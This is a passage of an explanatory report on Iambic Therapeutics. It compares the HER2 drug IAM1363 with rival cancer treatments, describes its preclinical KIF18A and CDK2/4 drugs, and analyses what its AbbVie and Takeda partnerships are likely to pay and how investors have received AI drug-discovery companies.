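| Zongertinib | The same, after other treatments | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| Zongertinib | The same, after a drug such as T-DXd | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Sevabertinib | HER2-mutant lung cancer, no earlier treatment | 52 of 73 (71%) |
| Sevabertinib | The same, after other treatments | 52 of 81 (64%) |
| Sevabertinib | The same, after a drug such as T-DXd | 21 of 55 (38%) |

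IAM1363 has the lowest response rate in the table, but the comparison is close to meaningless because response rates also depend on patients' treatment history and type of mutation. Zongertinib's rate falls from 77% to 48% across its three rows as patients' treatment history gets longer. All of those patients had mutations in the kinase itself. Among 20 other zongertinib patients whose HER2 mutations lay elsewhere, 30% responded, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR).

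The mix of patients can change the result just as much. A hypothetical drug might shrink tumours in 50% of lung cancers, 25% of breast cancers and 10% of other cancers. In a trial with 4 lung, 8 breast and 6 other patients, its average response rate would be about 26%. With 12 lung, 4 breast and 2 other patients, it would be 40%.

Trials also differ in who reads the scans. In zongertinib's trial, independent reviewers who didn't know the patients judged the responses, according to Springer Medicine. Doctors running a trial tend to judge responses a little more generously. Zongertinib's trial also set a target in advance, which was a response rate clearly above 30%. IAM1363 has not yet been tested that way.

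The table shows how strong the competition is, especially in lung cancer. Zongertinib also does well on side effects, with 17% of patients in its main group having a severe one that doctors attributed to the drug. Diarrhoea is more common with sevabertinib, affecting more than four in five patients. Both drugs can shrink tumours that have spread to the brain, and OncoDaily's *Beamion LUNG-1 Trial at ELCC* covers a group of patients in zongertinib's trial who had active brain tumours. So a selective HER2 pill that reaches the brain already exists for lung cancer, and Iambic would have to show that its own is better or works after the others fail.

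T-DXd is harder to beat on response rate, but it can inflame the lungs. The ESMO Daily Reporter's *Trastuzumab deruxtecan is moving to the curative setting* summarises a trial in early breast cancer in which 9.6% of patients on T-DXd developed this complication and two died of it, compared with 1.6% and no deaths on an older drug of the same type. A pill without attached chemotherapy might avoid much of that risk.

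### The combination with zanidatamab

The day after it announced the first patient results, Iambic said it would combine IAM1363 with zanidatamab, an antibody from Jazz that binds to two sites on HER2 at once. Jazz supplies its drug free. The patients will have HER2-positive breast cancer already treated with T-DXd.

That group is likely to change as doctors use T-DXd earlier in treatment. In the same early breast cancer trial, 92.4% of patients on T-DXd were alive after three years without the cancer returning in the breast or spreading, against 83.7% on the older drug. Fewer patients should relapse, but more of those who do will already have had T-DXd, and doctors have no clearly preferred treatment to give next.

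Whether another HER2 drug can help them depends on why T-DXd stopped working. If the cancer cells have become resistant to the attached chemotherapy but still rely on HER2, a drug that shuts HER2 down could work. If the cells have stopped making HER2, neither IAM1363 nor zanidatamab will help much. A new biopsy can often show which has happened, and the trial requires central testing for altered HER2 in some groups.

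Tucatinib's approval with trastuzumab shows that blocking HER2 from both outside and inside the cell can work. It is less certain how well IAM1363 and zanidatamab will work together. Lapatinib makes inactive HER2 accumulate on the cell surface, which gives an antibody more to bind, but irreversible inhibitors such as neratinib can speed up the removal of HER2 from the surface. If IAM1363 behaves like neratinib, zanidatamab will have less HER2 to bind, although the cell will also have less HER2 to signal with. Zanidatamab also often causes diarrhoea, so this group will test how well patients tolerate IAM1363.

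Zanidatamab can shrink some tumours by itself, which will make the combination's results hard to interpret. If 40% of patients respond to the two drugs together, a trial without a comparison group can't show how much IAM1363 contributed. To measure that, the trial would have to give some patients zanidatamab without IAM1363.

The other planned combinations suggest where Iambic hopes to use the drug. Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers* lists T-DXd, trastuzumab and capecitabine among the drugs in the trial. Tucatinib is given with trastuzumab and capecitabine, so Iambic may be preparing to compete with it directly. The list also includes carboplatin, pemetrexed and pembrolizumab, which are commonly given together as a first treatment for lung cancer.

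### The trial planned for 2027

Iambic plans to start a registrational trial of IAM1363 in 2027, pharmaphorum reported, and has set aside $75 million of the IPO money for the drug's midstage development. The phase 1/1b study is due to run until March 2028, according to Mount Sinai's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*, so the two trials would overlap. Cancer companies often run trials this way once they have settled on a dose.

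Much depends on which cancer Iambic chooses. HER2-mutant lung cancer offers the most predictable test, because selective pills clearly work there. A trial without a comparison group could be enough for accelerated approval, but the FDA reserves that route for drugs with a meaningful advantage over available treatments. That advantage will be harder to show as zongertinib and sevabertinib become established. Iambic could enrol only patients who have already taken one of them. Whether a type II drug still works in those patients depends on how their tumours became resistant. A mutation that keeps the other pills out of the ATP pocket might not block IAM1363, which binds a different shape of HER2, but it could.

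Breast cancer after T-DXd is a larger market with a less settled standard of care. It would probably require a randomised trial comparing IAM1363 with an existing treatment, which costs more and takes longer. IAM1363 would face less competition in HER2-altered kidney or ovarian cancer, but so few patients have these alterations that enrolment could take years.

In any of these, a larger trial would resolve much of the uncertainty left by the first 18 patients. If 28 of 100 patients with the same cancer responded, the confidence interval would run from about 20% to 38%, less than half as wide as the present one. That response rate could still be disappointing in lung cancer, where the approved pills do much better, but useful in breast cancer that has stopped responding to T-DXd.

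## What are the two other cancer drugs that the offering funds?

The offering also provides $15 million each for IAM217 and IAM-C1, two small molecules that no patient had taken when Iambic went public. Both interfere with cell division. IAM217 blocks KIF18A, a protein that helps line up the chromosomes before a cell splits in two. IAM-C1 blocks CDK2 and CDK4, two enzymes that prompt a cell to copy its DNA. No approved drug targets KIF18A, but drugs that block CDK4 have been a standard treatment for breast cancer for about a decade.

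### What KIF18A does when a cell divides

Before a human cell divides, it copies each of its 46 chromosomes, and the two copies stay joined. The cell then builds a spindle, a framework of protein fibres called microtubules that reach inwards from opposite ends of the cell. Fibres from one end attach to one copy, and fibres from the other end attach to the second copy. As the fibres grow and shrink, each joined pair moves back and forth until it settles near the middle.

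KIF18A is a kinesin, a motor protein that travels along microtubules. It collects at the microtubule tips that touch the chromosomes and slows the microtubules' growth, which reduces the chromosomes' swinging. The spindle assembly checkpoint prevents the cell from separating the chromosome copies until microtubules hold every pair. A cell stuck at this checkpoint for hours often dies.

Normal cells can divide without KIF18A. Their chromosomes line up less neatly, but the fibres stay attached. In *Chromosomally unstable tumor cells specifically require KIF18A for proliferation*, Marquis, Fonseca and colleagues (2021) inhibited several kinesins and found that cancer cells with unstable chromosomes, which gain and lose chromosomes as they divide, need KIF18A to keep multiplying. The biotechnology company Volastra identified the same target by searching a database of the genes that cancer cell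 lines need to grow, to find the ones that matter most to unstable lines, according to an abstract in its *KIF18A Inhibitors Publications*.

The reason seems to be that microtubules already grow unusually fast in unstable cells. In *KIF18A Maintains Kinetochore-Microtubule Attachments in CIN Cells by Limiting Microtubule Polymerization*, researchers treated several cell lines with sovilnesib, a KIF18A inhibitor. The drug sped up microtubule growth further in the most sensitive colon, ovarian and breast cancer lines, but not in a normal cell line. Adding a little taxol, which slows microtubule growth, returned growth in the colon cancer cells to about its earlier rate. More chromosomes then lined up and fewer cells got stuck while dividing, which is good evidence that the excess growth causes the damage.

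It also suggests that IAM217 and taxol could counteract each other in patients. That would be a problem because taxol, the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, is a standard treatment for ovarian and breast cancer, IAM217's main targets. But the experiment used a very low concentration of taxol, and the higher doses that patients receive kill cancer cells directly.

### Why breast and ovarian cancers

Iambic is aiming IAM217 at cancers in which unstable chromosomes are common. One is high-grade serous ovarian cancer, which makes up about 80% of US ovarian cancers, according to *The KIF18A Inhibitor ATX020 Induces Mitotic Arrest and DNA Damage* (Huang and Silver, 2025). These tumours typically have a mutated TP53 gene. This gene normally produces p53, a protein that stops or kills cells with the wrong number of chromosomes. Without working p53, unstable cells keep dividing.

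The other main target is triple-negative breast cancer, which also often has a TP53 mutation. These tumors lack the hormone receptors and the excess HER2 that other breast cancer drugs act on, so patients have fewer treatment options and IAM1363 would not help them.

A cancer with unstable chromosomes may still not respond to the drug. *Spindle Assembly Checkpoint Competency Determines Sensitivity to KIF18A Inhibition* compared two lines of small cell lung cancer cells. After 72 hours on a KIF18A inhibitor, cells of one line covered 46% of the dish, compared with 74% without the drug. The same dose had no significant effect on the other line. The response depended on the checkpoint, because the drug harms cells by keeping them stuck there. It does little to a cell whose checkpoint is too weak to stop it from dividing.

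Iambic therefore needs a way to choose patients. Suppose 40% of ovarian tumours are sensitive and the drug shrinks 60% of those. The response rate would be 24% in unselected patients and 60% in patients chosen with a perfect test for sensitivity. Iambic plans to use biological markers in developing IAM217. *Seize the engine*, a review of cell-cycle drugs for breast cancer, argues that new drugs of this type will probably succeed only if developers select patients this way.

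### What Iambic has shown in the laboratory

Iambic's most detailed results are for IAM-K1, a molecule it presented in April 2025 in *A Novel KIF18A Inhibitor for Targeting Chromosomal Instability in Cancer*. IAM217 may be the same molecule under a new name or a closely related one, so these results are only a guide to how IAM217 will perform.

IAM-K1 is one of a series of compounds that halve KIF18A's activity at concentrations below 30 nanomoles per litre. The compounds act at least 300 times more strongly on KIF18A than on other kinesins that healthy cells need, and they did little harm to normal dividing cells or blood-forming cells from bone marrow. IAM-K1 barely affects the main liver enzymes that break down other medicines, which matters because cancer patients often take several. In mice with a human ovarian tumour, repeated doses caused lasting tumour shrinkage without weight loss.

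The lack of weight loss is more informative than it would be for many cancer drugs. Some drugs act only on the human form of a protein, so a mouse with a human tumour can look healthy because the drug doesn't affect the mouse's own protein. In *Small-molecule inhibition of kinesin KIF18A reveals a mitotic vulnerability*, two other KIF18A inhibitors acted about equally on the human and mouse proteins. If Iambic's molecule does too, its mouse experiment did test whether healthy tissue can tolerate the drug.

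Iambic also found that IAM-K1 was two to three times as potent as sovilnesib and had a similar effect on tumours at a lower concentration in the blood. A lower dose could mean fewer side effects unrelated to KIF18A. But a potency gain of this size is not unusual. *Identification of the KIF18A alpha-4 helix as a therapeutic target* reports that a compound differing from sovilnesib by a single atom was five times as potent against the purified protein.

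The tumour in Iambic's mouse experiment came from OVCAR-3, an ovarian cancer cell line that other researchers had already found to be highly sensitive to KIF18A inhibitors. It was a reasonable choice for a first test, but success in a line this sensitive is weak evidence of how many patients' tumours would respond.

The ability to reach the brain could set IAM217 apart. Iambic describes the drug as brain-penetrant on its pipeline page, without giving a measurement, and wants to treat patients whose cancer has spread to the brain. This would matter most in triple-negative breast cancer, which spreads there far more often than ovarian cancer does.

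### Rival KIF18A drugs are already in patients

At least three other KIF18A inhibitors entered human trials before IAM217.

| Drug | Company | Stage | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovilnesib | Volastra, originally Amgen | Early trials | High-grade serous ovarian and others |
| VLS-1488 | Volastra | Phase 1/2 | Solid tumours with unstable chromosomes |
| ATX-295 | Accent Therapeutics | Phase 1/2, first patient April 2025 | Ovarian, triple-negative breast and others |
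| IAM217 | Iambic | Application reportedly filed October 2026 | Triple-negative breast, ovarian and others |

MedPath's *KIF18A emerges as promising cancer target* describes both Volastra drugs as having favourable safety and early effects on tumours, especially highly unstable ones. This encourages hope for IAM217 because it suggests that blocking KIF18A can work in people at doses they tolerate. But "early effects" could mean anything from a few tumours that stopped growing to a high response rate.

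MedPath and Drug Discovery News' *Targeting chromosomal chaos* report that sovilnesib and ATX-295 also have the FDA's Fast Track status for ovarian cancer. The status gives a company more contact with the FDA and lets it submit an approval application in parts. The FDA can grant it on laboratory data alone, so it is weak evidence that a drug works. A year after ATX-295's first patient, Accent Therapeutics (2026) presented results from preclinical models.

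Accent plans to look for tumours that have undergone whole-genome doubling, in which a cell ends up with twice the normal set of chromosomes. Iambic could adopt a similar test if that marker predicts who responds, and otherwise will have learned that it doesn't from research its rival paid for.

Insilico Medicine, one of the best-known AI drug companies, also used its own AI software to design a KIF18A inhibitor. It lists the drug as being in the studies that come before an application for human trials.

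### How CDK4 and CDK2 start the copying of DNA

IAM-C1 acts earlier in the cell cycle. In a resting cell, the retinoblastoma protein (Rb) prevents DNA replication by holding on to E2F, a group of proteins that switch on the genes needed to copy DNA. Growth signals make the cell produce cyclin D, which activates CDK4 and its close relative CDK6. These two kinases attach phosphate to Rb, which then starts to release E2F.

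The freed E2F switches on further genes, including CCNE1, which encodes cyclin E. Cyclin E activates CDK2, which adds more phosphate to Rb and frees more E2F. Once this loop is running, the cell copies its DNA even if the growth signal stops.

The most common type of breast cancer, HR+/HER2−, grows in response to hormones such as oestrogen. Its cells have hormone receptors but no excess HER2. Patients with advanced disease usually take a hormone-blocking drug with one of three CDK4/6 inhibitors (palbociclib, ribociclib or abemaciclib). These drugs often hold the cancer back for years, but most tumours eventually start growing again.

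One reason is that a tumour can activate CDK2 without help from CDK4 or CDK6. If its cells have extra copies of CCNE1, for example, they make so much cyclin E that CDK2 attaches phosphate to Rb despite the drug. For a long time, researchers couldn't easily test whether blocking CDK2 would stop this, because they had no drug that blocked CDK2 without affecting related enzymes. *INX-315, a Selective CDK2 Inhibitor, Induces Cell Cycle Arrest and Senescence* (2024) describes such a drug. In the laboratory, INX-315 stopped the growth of cancers with extra CCNE1 and of breast cancers that had become resistant to CDK4/6 drugs.

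A drug that blocks both CDK4 and CDK2 could therefore prevent this kind of resistance, but tumours could still resist it in other ways. Some resistant tumours have lost Rb, so keeping phosphate off it can't help. Others make more CDK6, which a drug designed to spare CDK6 would leave active.

### Why spare CDK6, and does IAM-C1 do it?

Blood-forming cells in the bone marrow depend heavily on CDK6. In palbociclib's main trial, about two thirds of patients had severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Patients take the drug for three weeks and then stop for one so that their blood can recover, but cancer cells can also start dividing again during the break. With a drug that spared CDK6, patients might be able to take a higher dose without a break.

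Such a molecule is hard to design because it has to block CDK4 but not the very similar CDK6, and CDK2 but not the very similar CDK1, which every dividing cell needs. By the formula used earlier for IAM1363, a dose that blocks 90% of CDK4 would also block 47% of CDK6 if the drug were 10 times as selective for CDK4, and 8% if it were 100 times as selective.

Whether IAM-C1 has this profile is unconfirmed. Iambic says it designed IAM-C1 to target CDK2 and CDK4 specifically, and expects it to be better tolerated and to work for longer than CDK4/6 drugs. This description implies that IAM-C1 spares CDK6, but the company's pipeline page gives no selectivity figures for CDK6 or CDK1, which would settle the question. An Iambic patent disclosed in February 2024 covers compounds that block CDK2, CDK4, CDK6 or some combination of them, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Iambic Therapeutics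 Inc.'*. The patent is little reason to doubt that IAM-C1 is selective, because patents usually cover more than a company intends to use.

### What happened when Pfizer blocked both enzymes

Pfizer, which makes palbociclib, has tested the same idea with two separate drugs, the CDK2 inhibitor PF-07104091 and the CDK4 inhibitor atirmociclib. Doctors gave both drugs to 26 patients with HR+/HER2− breast cancer who had already received many treatments. Tumours responded in 27.8%, and the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 8.3 months, according to JNCCN 360, a news site for cancer specialists.

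The 27.8% response rate probably covers only the patients whose tumours doctors could measure. It matches 5 responses in 18 patients but is impossible with all 26, since seven responses would be 26.9% and eight would be 30.8%. IAM1363's first results were also 5 of 18, so this rate is just as uncertain. The result supports the idea of blocking both enzymes, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the CDK2 drug added.

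Neutropenia was still the most common severe side effect of atirmociclib, even though the drug largely spares CDK6. The investigators called it manageable, and it may well have been less frequent than with palbociclib. But IAM-C1 probably won't eliminate neutropenia, however selective it is.

An advantage of using two drugs instead of one is that doctors can adjust each dose separately. IAM-C1's structure fixes how strongly it blocks CDK2 relative to CDK4. If it were five times weaker against CDK2, a dose that blocked 90% of CDK4 would block only 64% of CDK2, and raising the dose to block more CDK2 would also affect CDK6 and CDK1 more. But a single drug is simpler to take and test, and Iambic can develop it without a partner.

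In September 2024, Iambic called its CDK2/4 drug "potential first-in-class", meaning it could be the first of its kind. NiKang Therapeutics now has a competing pill, NKT5097, which makes the cell destroy both CDK2 and CDK4 instead of blocking them. BioCentury reported in *CDK2 inhibitors at AACR* (2024) that NiKang and AstraZeneca had also presented laboratory data on drugs aimed at CDK2 alone. Doctors could combine such a drug with an existing CDK4/6 inhibitor, so Iambic has to compete with combinations as well as other single pills.

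### Where the two applications stand

In late September 2026, pharmaphorum reported that both drugs were still in preclinical development and that Iambic expected to apply to start human trials of each before the end of the year. Iambic filed the application for IAM217 on 5 October, according to Nexithon Technologies.

The FDA has 30 days to object, so if that date is right, Iambic could have started the trial from about 4 November unless the agency put it on hold. By late November, Iambic had not announced clearance or a first patient, and its pipeline page still described IAM217 as advancing towards the clinic. The FDA keeps these applications confidential, and companies often announce nothing until they have treated a patient. A newly listed company would probably disclose a hold because it would matter to investors, so the silence more likely means that Iambic is still setting up the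 trial.

Iambic has not announced a filing for IAM-C1, and only a few weeks remain before the end-of-year target. The programme is one of Iambic's oldest. The company named a CDK2/4 inhibitor among the drugs it would advance with its October 2023 funding round, so the first patient will come more than three years after that announcement. IAM1363 took about two years from the start of the programme to phase 1, by Iambic's count. The company may have put IAM1363 first while money was limited, or needed longer to find a molecule with the right selectivity for IAM-C1.

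### More chances, but not an open field

If each of Iambic's three drugs had the 5.3% chance of approval that is average for a cancer programme entering phase 1, and their fates were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be

1 − (1 − 0.053)³ ≈ 15%

or nearly three times the chance with one drug. This is a rough figure, and it assumes that both new drugs reach phase 1. The three targets are different enough that failure of one drug would say little about the biology of the others. But the same chemists and models produced all three, so a common weakness, such as poor prediction of side effects, could affect them all.

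The risks also differ, because KIF18A is an unproven target. CDK4 is proven, but Iambic's drug would have to outperform established drugs. If all three drugs succeeded, Iambic would have one for each main group of breast cancer: HER2-positive, triple-negative and HR+/HER2−.

Iambic released its first patient results for IAM1363 about 19 months after the first dose. If IAM217 followed the same schedule from early 2027, its first results would arrive in the second half of 2028, more than three years after Accent treated its first patient. By then, the rivals' trials should show whether KIF18A is a good target. If it is, Iambic will need to show that reaching the brain, or some other difference, makes a later drug worth using.

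## What did AbbVie agree to, and what do Iambic's partnerships pay?

Iambic owns its three cancer drugs and pays for their trials. It also designs drugs for larger companies, which usually pay for the later stages of development and keep most of what the drugs earn. Its newest partner is AbbVie, best known for drugs that treat arthritis and other immune diseases. The two companies announced a multi-year agreement on 21 September 2026, the day Iambic publicly filed its prospectus.

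Iambic will use version 3 of its Enchant model to help AbbVie find small molecules in immunology, neuroscience and oncology. AbbVie will pay Iambic an upfront fee, milestone payments if the work reaches agreed steps, and royalties on sales of any drug that gets to market. The companies have not disclosed the amounts, pharmaphorum reported.

### What each company hopes to gain

Jonathon Sedgwick, who runs discovery research at AbbVie, said the goal was to design better molecules more efficiently and raise the chance of success. Nicholas Donoghoe, AbbVie's chief business and strategy officer, presented Iambic's models as tools for the company's own scientists. Robinson said the technology is meant to complement the work of AbbVie's discovery teams. Drug chemists often assess a molecule's properties one at a time, but Iambic says its platform can optimise them together.

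Iambic's models could plausibly make the search more efficient. Raising the probability of success is harder, because even a well-made molecule fails if it acts on the wrong protein. In agreements like these, the larger company usually picks the protein.

Iambic's chief executive, Tom Miller, said the agreement reinforced the company's position as a leader among AI drug discovery platforms. The agreement brings in money without Iambic issuing new shares, and gives the company work in immunology and neuroscience, where it has no drug of its own in trials.

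### What is still undisclosed

The announced terms do not specify how many drugs the companies will work on, whether Iambic may pursue the same targets for anyone else, or who will own the laboratory measurements. Iambic retrains its models on new laboratory results, so the right to train on AbbVie's data could be quite valuable.

A prospectus must describe contracts important to the company's business, and the company usually has to file copies. But SEC rules let it black out details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors, so the filed copies may not show the payment amounts. pharmaphorum covered the filing and the agreement together and reported no terms beyond those announced.

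AbbVie's other agreements give a rough idea of the upfront payment. It paid $30 million in an earlier AI deal, according to Endpoints News' *AbbVie’s new AI deal; Roche's PhIII win in breast cancer*. It paid $64 million to Tentarix Biotherapeutics, which designs large biological drugs, according to RTTNews' *AbbVie Teams Up With Tentarix To Develop Multi-specific Biologics For Oncology, Immunology*. A payment in that range would cover four to eleven months of Iambic's spending, if the company still spends the $72 million to $82 million a year estimated from its funding rounds. Iambic's payment could be much smaller, since companies like to publicise large upfront payments and Iambic hasn't published this one.

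### Who does the work, and who owns the drug

In a typical agreement, scientists from both companies first agree on what the molecule must do, such as how strongly it must bind to its target and how long it must last in the body. The smaller company then designs, makes and tests molecules until one meets those criteria. The larger company decides whether to develop that molecule further. If it does, it pays for the trials and sells the drug if regulators approve it.

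The larger company therefore carries most of the financial risk. If a drug fails in phase 3, AbbVie might lose $150 million or more on the trial, while Iambic would lose only the payments it had hoped for. In return, AbbVie would keep most of the revenue if the drug succeeded. Such contracts also usually let the larger company withdraw at short notice, even for reasons unrelated to the drug, such as a change of strategy.

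Iambic will receive royalties, which implies that AbbVie will sell any resulting drugs, but it is unknown whether AbbVie must exercise an option first. AbbVie has options in its deals with Tentarix and Neomorph, which let it inspect a molecule before committing more money. It can buy each Tentarix programme once Tentarix has chosen a candidate. It can also license drugs from Neomorph, which works on small molecules that make cells destroy disease proteins. RTTNews' *AbbVie To Collaborate With Neomorph To Develop Molecular Glue Degraders* puts the option fees and milestones in that deal at up to $1.64 billion.

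AbbVie's royalties to Iambic are tiered, which normally means the rate rises with sales. Suppose Iambic gets 5% of the first $500 million of yearly sales, 7% of the next $500 million and 9% of anything above that (these rates are invented). On yearly sales of $1.2 billion, it would receive $25 million + $35 million + $18 million = $78 million. Royalties apply to net sales, meaning sales after discounts and rebates.

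### Why partners seldom pay the headline sum

The headline sum of a deal is the total the smaller company would receive, before royalties, if every programme succeeded at every step. The example below shows how far that sum can exceed what the company should expect to receive. It uses invented payments for one cancer drug. Paul and colleagues estimated that about a third of projects reach human trials, and the chances for later steps are BIO's success rates for cancer. Two chances are assumptions: that half of projects produce a candidate, and that half of approved drugs sell enough to trigger the last payment.

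| Step | Payment (invented) | Chance of reaching it | Payment × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner accepts a candidate | $5M | 50% | $2.5M |
| Phase 1 starts | $10M | 33% | $3.3M |
| Phase 2 starts | $20M | 16% | $3.2M |
| Phase 3 starts | $40M | 4.0% | $1.6M |
| Approval | $125M | 1.7% | $2.2M |
| Sales pass a set level | $200M | 0.9% | $1.7M |
| Total | $400M | | $14.5M |

The expected payment is 3.6% of the headline sum. Four such programmes would make a "$1.6 billion deal" with expected milestone payments of $58 million. If the partner also paid $30 million upfront, that would be less than 2% of the headline sum but about a third of what the smaller company could expect to receive.

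The size of the early payments matters most, because the first three steps account for 62% of the expected value but 9% of the headline sum. A company can make a deal look much larger, at little cost to its partner, by adding a big payment for sales that will probably never happen.

The wait lowers the value further. A project moving at average speed reaches approval about 16 years after it starts. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, $125 million paid in 16 years is worth about $27 million today, even if payment is certain.

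Even if Iambic's models doubled the phase 2 success rate, which nobody has shown they can do, the expected payment would rise only from $14.5 million to $20 million, or 5% of the headline amount. Absci, which also designs drugs for partners, warns in an SEC filing that possibly none of its partnered drugs will reach development or regulatory milestones.

### Takeda and the other partners

The Japanese drug company Takeda signed a similar agreement in February 2026, and more of its terms are public. Iambic will work on a small set of drug programmes, at first in cancer and in gastrointestinal and inflammatory diseases. Takeda also gets access to NeuralPLexer, Iambic's structure model, for its own research. Takeda makes an upfront payment, covers research costs and pays separately for the technology. Iambic (2026) said the success-based payments "could exceed $1.7 billion", and it would also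 receive royalties.

At the 3.6% in the example, Takeda's $1.7 billion of milestones would have an expected value of about $62 million. The true value could easily be half or twice that, depending on how the payments are divided among the steps. Private investors had put $462 million into Iambic before its IPO, according to Wu. The $1.7 billion is almost four times that amount, and the $62 million is about an eighth of it. Iambic published the conditional total but not the upfront payment, the only part it was sure to receive.

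| Partner | Announced | What the partner gets | What Iambic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundbeck | September 2024 | Search for a migraine drug | – |
| Revolution Medicines | 2025 | Access to NeuralPLexer | Protein structures and libraries of molecules |
| Jazz | October 2025 | A trial of its antibody with IAM1363 | Free supplies of the antibody |
| Takeda | February 2026 | Drug design, access to NeuralPLexer | Upfront, research and technology payments, milestones, royalties |
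| AbbVie | September 2026 | Drug design with Enchant version 3 | Upfront payment, milestones, royalties |

Lundbeck, a Danish company that specialises in brain diseases, wanted a single small-molecule drug, BioWorld reported. The Lundbeck deal is the narrowest and oldest of the three discovery agreements.

Iambic Therapeutics (2025) described its agreement with Revolution Medicines, a US cancer company, as an exchange of proprietary data for access to NeuralPLexer, and mentioned no payment. According to PharmaCompass, the data include structures and molecular libraries that Iambic will use in its own search for drugs. Iambic can train its models on measured structures, so the data may be worth more to it than a modest fee.

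Jazz is supplying zanidatamab free for the IAM1363 trial, which saves Iambic from buying an expensive antibody. If the combination works, Jazz may sell more zanidatamab. Jazz's decision to supply the drug is mild evidence that IAM1363 is worth testing, but Jazz did not buy discovery work, so the decision has no bearing on whether Iambic's software can find drugs for other companies.

pharmaphorum also names Bayer as a partner, without describing what the two companies do together. Bayer is also a rival, since it sells the lung cancer pill sevabertinib.

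### How much revenue have the partnerships produced?

The total Iambic has booked from its partners is unconfirmed. Neither its announcement of the Takeda deal nor pharmaphorum's report on the IPO filing gives the figure. Even the official figure has to be read with care because of the accounting rules.

Under US accounting rules, a company books an upfront payment as revenue gradually if the money pays for work it has yet to do. Suppose AbbVie paid $30 million (again an invented figure) for three years of research. Iambic would book about $10 million a year, but less than $0.3 million in the accounts to the end of September 2026, which include only the first ten days of the agreement. The rest of the payment would appear on the balance sheet as deferred revenue, a liability for work Iambic still owes. A jump in deferred revenue after September would be a good clue to the size of AbbVie's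 payment, unless another partner paid at about the same time.

Takeda's payments for research costs count as revenue, but Iambic spends much of the money on the scientists and chemicals the work requires. So collaboration revenue could grow quickly while adding little to the cash available for Iambic's own trials.

Milestone payments tend to be large and infrequent. A company might book $10 million when a drug enters phase 1 and nothing more from that drug for two years, so high revenue in one year doesn't reliably predict revenue in the next.

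### Is a partnership evidence that the technology works?

Miller said the Takeda agreement "further validates" Iambic's technology. Small companies often say this about deals with large partners. When AbbVie signed with EvolveImmune Therapeutics, which designs antibodies that direct immune cells against tumours, EvolveImmune's chief executive called the deal "tremendous validation", according to Onco This Week's *AbbVie and EvolveImmune Therapeutics Announce Collaboration and Option-to-License Agreement*.

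The claim has some merit, because a large drug company can run a test that outsiders can't. AbbVie has decades of unpublished measurements on its own molecules. It could send Iambic the structures of 500 of them, withhold the results, and compare Enchant's predictions with what its laboratories had found. Those results could not have been in Enchant's training data, as the results used in Iambic's published tests may have been. AbbVie could also run its own models on the same molecules.

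AbbVie's praise for Enchant's accuracy is consistent with such a test, but neither company has published one. Takeda's decision to pay for NeuralPLexer is perhaps better evidence, because free structure models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 were available. Takeda must have thought Iambic's model, or the help that comes with it, was worth paying for.

No test before signing can show whether the resulting drugs will help patients. AbbVie paid $8.7 billion for Cerevel Therapeutics, largely to get emraclidine, a schizophrenia drug that had already been through early human trials. In November 2024 emraclidine failed in two phase 2 trials, and AbbVie's shares fell by more than 12%, BioWorld reported. AbbVie was wrong about that drug even after seeing data from patients, so its judgement of molecules that don't exist yet is weak evidence that they will work. The comparison is a little unfair to AbbVie,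 since judging software against known measurements is easier than predicting the result of a psychiatric trial.

AbbVie signs many deals, which also weakens the argument. Two months after its agreement with Iambic, it reached one worth up to $2.5 billion with the German company Disco Pharmaceuticals (Gibney, 2026, *AbbVie busts a move with Disco in $2.5B dance*). In March, Alloy Therapeutics agreed to design an antibody discovery platform for AbbVie (Alloy Therapeutics, 2026). An AbbVie subsidiary, DJS Antibodies, has a deal with Etcembly, which also uses AI to design biological drugs. AbbVie is also one of several drug companies pooling their structural data to train a shared AI model, which gives it an alternative to NeuralPLexer.

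The deals with Disco, Neomorph and EvolveImmune have headline sums of $2.5 billion, $1.64 billion and $1.4 billion, or about $5.5 billion in total. At the 3.6% from the example, AbbVie would expect to pay only about $200 million, spread over many years. At that price, it can afford to back several technologies even if it expects most of them to disappoint. To sign with Iambic, AbbVie only had to believe that the models had a reasonable chance of being useful, not that they work.

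On the other hand, large drug companies turn down most of the proposals they receive, and three of them have hired Iambic to find drugs, so its models are unlikely to be worthless. The deals are weaker evidence that the models are better than those of Iambic's competitors, many of which also have large partners.

Later payments would be more informative, because a partner makes them only after seeing results. EvolveImmune reached its first candidate with AbbVie about 18 months after their agreement (EvolveImmune Therapeutics, 2026), and AbbVie owed it a milestone payment. By then AbbVie's scientists had a specific molecule to examine. A payment for starting phase 2 would be even more informative, because AbbVie would have seen how the drug behaved in people and decided to spend tens of millions of dollars on the next trial.

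If work began soon after signing and kept to Iambic's stated pace of about 24 months, the Takeda partnership would produce an application for human trials in early 2028 and the AbbVie partnership would produce one in autumn 2028. The Lundbeck programme reached 24 months in September 2026. A delay could also come from a difficult target or a partner in no hurry.

Even reaching a milestone on time wouldn't show how much the models contributed, because chemists also produce drug candidates without them. AbbVie will be better able to judge, since it can compare the work with its own programmes on similar targets. If it extends the agreement after several years or adds programmes, that will be better evidence of the models' contribution than its decision to sign.

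## How have investors received Iambic and other AI drug companies?

Large drug companies keep signing deals with AI drug designers, but Bell noted that several of the designers that went public before Iambic have lost much of their market value. Iambic's shares rose by more than half in their first two days of trading, then fell below the offering price within four weeks.

### What went wrong at Recursion, Exscientia and BenevolentAI

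Recursion Pharmaceuticals, in Salt Lake City, uses robots to photograph cells treated with thousands of compounds, and machine learning to spot useful effects. It went public in April 2021 at $18 a share and raised $436 million. In October 2026 the shares traded at just under $4, about 78% below the offering price.

Most of that loss came before any major Recursion drug had failed. Biotech shares in general peaked in February 2021, and the XBI, a widely held fund of US biotech companies, roughly halved between Recursion's IPO and May 2022. Recursion's shares fell further, to between $5 and $6. In July 2023 NVIDIA invested $50 million in Recursion, and the shares rose 78% in a day, though there was no news about any of its drugs.

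The bad trial news came later, in September 2024, when Recursion reported phase 2 results for REC-994, its most advanced drug, intended for a disease of leaking blood vessels in the brain. The drug seemed safe but did not clearly help patients. Recursion dropped it in May 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early hints of benefit on brain scans. By the end of 2025 the XBI had climbed back to within about 10% of its April 2021 level, but Recursion's shares had not recovered. The general slump therefore explains much of the early fall but not why the shares are still so low.

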